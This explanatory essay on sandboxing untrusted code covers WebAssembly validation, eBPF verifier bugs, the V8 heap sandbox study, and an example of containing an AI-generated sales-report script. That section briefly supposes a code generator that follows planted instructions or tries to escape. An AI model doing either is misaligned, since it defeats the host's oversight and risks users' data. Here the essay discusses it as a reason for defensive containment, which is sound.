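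*Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* (Watt, 2018) translates the WebAssembly standard into a form that a computer can check and proves its type system sound. This means that a valid module never reaches a state for which the language has no rule. A trap is not such a state, because the rules define what happens. *AEGIS* (2025) proves a similar theorem for an extended version of the language.

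These proofs cover the language, but a host still has to compile each module into machine code. Native Client checked the final instructions, whereas WebAssembly is checked before compilation, so a compiler bug could let a valid module escape the sandbox. Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly outside the browser, therefore adds further barriers, including processor protections that may limit the damage from such a bug.

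Validation also leaves a module exposed to its own bugs, even though it protects the host from the module. According to WebAssembly's documentation, the bounds check applies to the memory as a whole, so a faulty module can still overwrite one piece of its own data with another. An attacker who supplies hostile data to such a module might be able to make it misuse the functions it has imported.

### A verifier that kept growing

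Linux uses a similar checker for eBPF, a system for loading small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. An administrator might load a program to count network packets. A mistake in the kernel could expose the whole machine, so a component called the verifier checks each program before it runs. eBPF has its own small instruction set, and the verifier rejects any program it can't confirm is safe.

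The eBPF verifier has a much harder task than WebAssembly's. WebAssembly can test an address when the program uses it, while the eBPF verifier tries to establish before the program runs that most accesses will be safe. It follows the possible paths through the program and calculates the range of values each variable could have. If an array has 16 entries and the verifier calculates that an index must be between 0 and 15, the program can use the index without a run-time test.

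The verifier's check depends on the real value always falling within the calculated range. If the calculation is wrong, nothing else stops the access. In 2020, researchers found that the verifier got the range wrong after certain 32-bit operations (CVE-2020-8835), which let an approved program read and write kernel memory that it should not have reached. Linux's developers fixed this by removing the faulty calculation, but a related error in another group of operations (CVE-2021-3490) needed its own fix a year later.

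Part of the difficulty was that programmers kept wanting to do more with eBPF. Programs were originally limited to 4,096 instructions and couldn't contain loops. In 2019, the developers raised the limit to a million for privileged users and began to allow loops that the verifier could show would end. Each addition gave the verifier more to check, and it grew from about 2,000 lines of code in 2014 to more than 20,000 a decade later. Since 2022, the kernel's default settings have barred ordinary users from loading eBPF programs. By default, Linux therefore no longer relies on the verifier to contain programs from untrusted users, though it is still useful for catching administrators' mistakes.

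### What the stronger checkers have in common

Compared with the filter that n8n used for workflow expressions, these systems differ in four ways that matter for security:

| | Native Client | WebAssembly | eBPF | n8n's old filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Restricted machine code | Designed for validation | Small at first, then extended | Much of JavaScript |
| Code with no rule | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Passed through unchanged |
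| Shared by default | Fixed entry points to the host | Nothing | Some kernel data and functions | The server's built-in objects |
| Checker | Under 600 statements, with a later version proved | One pass, with type rules proved sound | Over 20,000 lines | A rewriter, syntax checks and a run-time sanitizer |

If a language is small and precisely defined, a checker can have a rule for every construct, and an allowlist makes it reject any construct the rules omit. If host and guest share no objects by default, the checker needs to examine only the guest's code. If the checker is small enough, people can prove that it enforces its rules.

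These conditions come from only a few systems, and they depend on each other. eBPF has an allowlist and a defined language, but its verifier became too complicated for anyone to be confident in all of it. WebAssembly is growing too. *Beyond Source Compatibility*, a paper on running WebAssembly in aircraft software, cites the announcement that version 3.0 was complete in September 2025. Growth is less dangerous when every new instruction has its own typing rule, but it still adds code to the compiler.

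JavaScript is hard to bring up to this standard because what ordinary code does depends on objects that other code can change. The host can prevent such changes by freezing those objects or sharing none of them.

### Nineteen bugs in V8's inner barrier

Even a program that passes a sound checker has to run on an engine, and engines have bugs. V8 contains several compilers that speed up programs by making assumptions about them. A bug in one of these compilers may let a program corrupt the memory where V8 keeps its objects. Google therefore added the *heap sandbox*, an inner barrier meant to stop such a program from damaging the rest of the process.

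The heap sandbox keeps most of a program's objects in a separate region of memory. Instead of using ordinary memory addresses, these objects refer to each other by their distance from the start of the region, and to anything outside it by an entry number in a protected table. Even an attacker who rewrites every byte in the region should therefore be unable to point to anything beyond it.

Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard (2025), in *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection*, tested this by assuming that the attacker already controlled the whole region. Their tool, SbxBrk, changed values in the region just before V8's trusted code read them. It found 19 security bugs that let an attacker get past the barrier. Some were in code that read a value twice and relied on it staying the same, which is the mistake in `safeDiv`. In general, the trusted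 code relied on data from the region being well formed. The researchers reported the bugs to Google.

None of the 19 flaws alone would let an ordinary web page take over a browser, because an attacker would first need another flaw to gain control of the region. n8n now relies on the barrier between isolates, which is different from the heap sandbox. But the study gives an idea of how hard it is to secure a wide boundary. Bars and colleagues point out that any V8 code that handles data from the region can be attacked, including all of JavaScript's built-in functions.

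Firefox compiles some of its libraries, such as those that read fonts, to WebAssembly and runs them in a sandbox. A font library is easier to isolate than a JavaScript engine, which is closely tied to the rest of the browser. The font library exchanges only a limited range of data with the browser, and Firefox's tools mark whatever comes back as untrusted until the browser has checked it.

### A report script with two permissions

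Suppose a company asks an AI model for a script that adds up last quarter's sales. The host supplies two functions, one to read an entry in the sales table and one to write a number in a report:

```js
let total = 0;
for (let row = 0; row < 90; row++) {
  total = total + readSales(row);
}
writeReport(total);
```

The generator can write the program in any language that compiles to WebAssembly. The host validates only the compiled module, not the source code. It then checks the module's imports against an allowlist of two names and refuses to run the module if it has any other imports.

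If the validator, the engine and the two host functions work correctly, the script can't open a file, contact a server or read the host's memory. This holds whether the generator made a mistake, followed planted instructions or tried to escape. It also doesn't require anyone to understand the script, which might be thousands of lines long. Coercion attacks like those on ADsafe can't occur either, because the row number is a plain integer with no `valueOf` method to run. The host function still has to check that the row exists.

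None of this makes the total correct. If the generator starts the loop at row 1, the script leaves out the first sale, but the module is still valid. It would also be valid if it counted refunds as income. To catch such errors, the company needs tests, a second calculation or someone who knows roughly what the figure should be.

The script could also misuse a function it is allowed to call. If `readSales` returned customers' names as well as amounts, and the report went to everyone in the company, the script could publish the names. The host can address this by giving the script less access, for example a version of `readSales` that returns only amounts and a version of `writeReport` that saves a draft for someone to approve. Validation enforces the permissions the host has chosen, so it can't prevent misuse that those permissions allow.

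Validation doesn't ensure that the script will finish. By Rice's theorem, no checker could guarantee this without also rejecting some scripts that would have finished. The eBPF verifier does reject some such programs, while most WebAssembly hosts set a limit at run time. *Security model*, the documentation of a small WebAssembly runtime, describes an allowance called fuel, some of which is used each time the program calls a function or repeats a loop. The runtime also limits memory and the number of calls to the host. A script that runs out of fuel stops without a report, but the server keeps working.

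Timing is the hardest of these problems to deal with. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the guesses processors make to save time. When a program tests whether an address is within bounds, the processor may guess that it is and start reading before the test finishes. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the result, but the read leaves a trace in its cache, a small store of recently used data. Later reads of that data are slightly faster, and a program that can measure the difference may be able to work out a secret it was not allowed to read.

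The program can do this without breaking any of WebAssembly's rules, because the rules cover what a program computes but not how long it takes. The WebAssembly standard warns of such attacks and leaves it to the host to prevent them. The terms of Google's Native Client contest had likewise excluded covert-channel attacks, which pass information by hidden means. For the sales report, the host can withhold a clock, which makes the timing differences harder to measure. It can also run the script in a separate process that holds no passwords or other customers' data.
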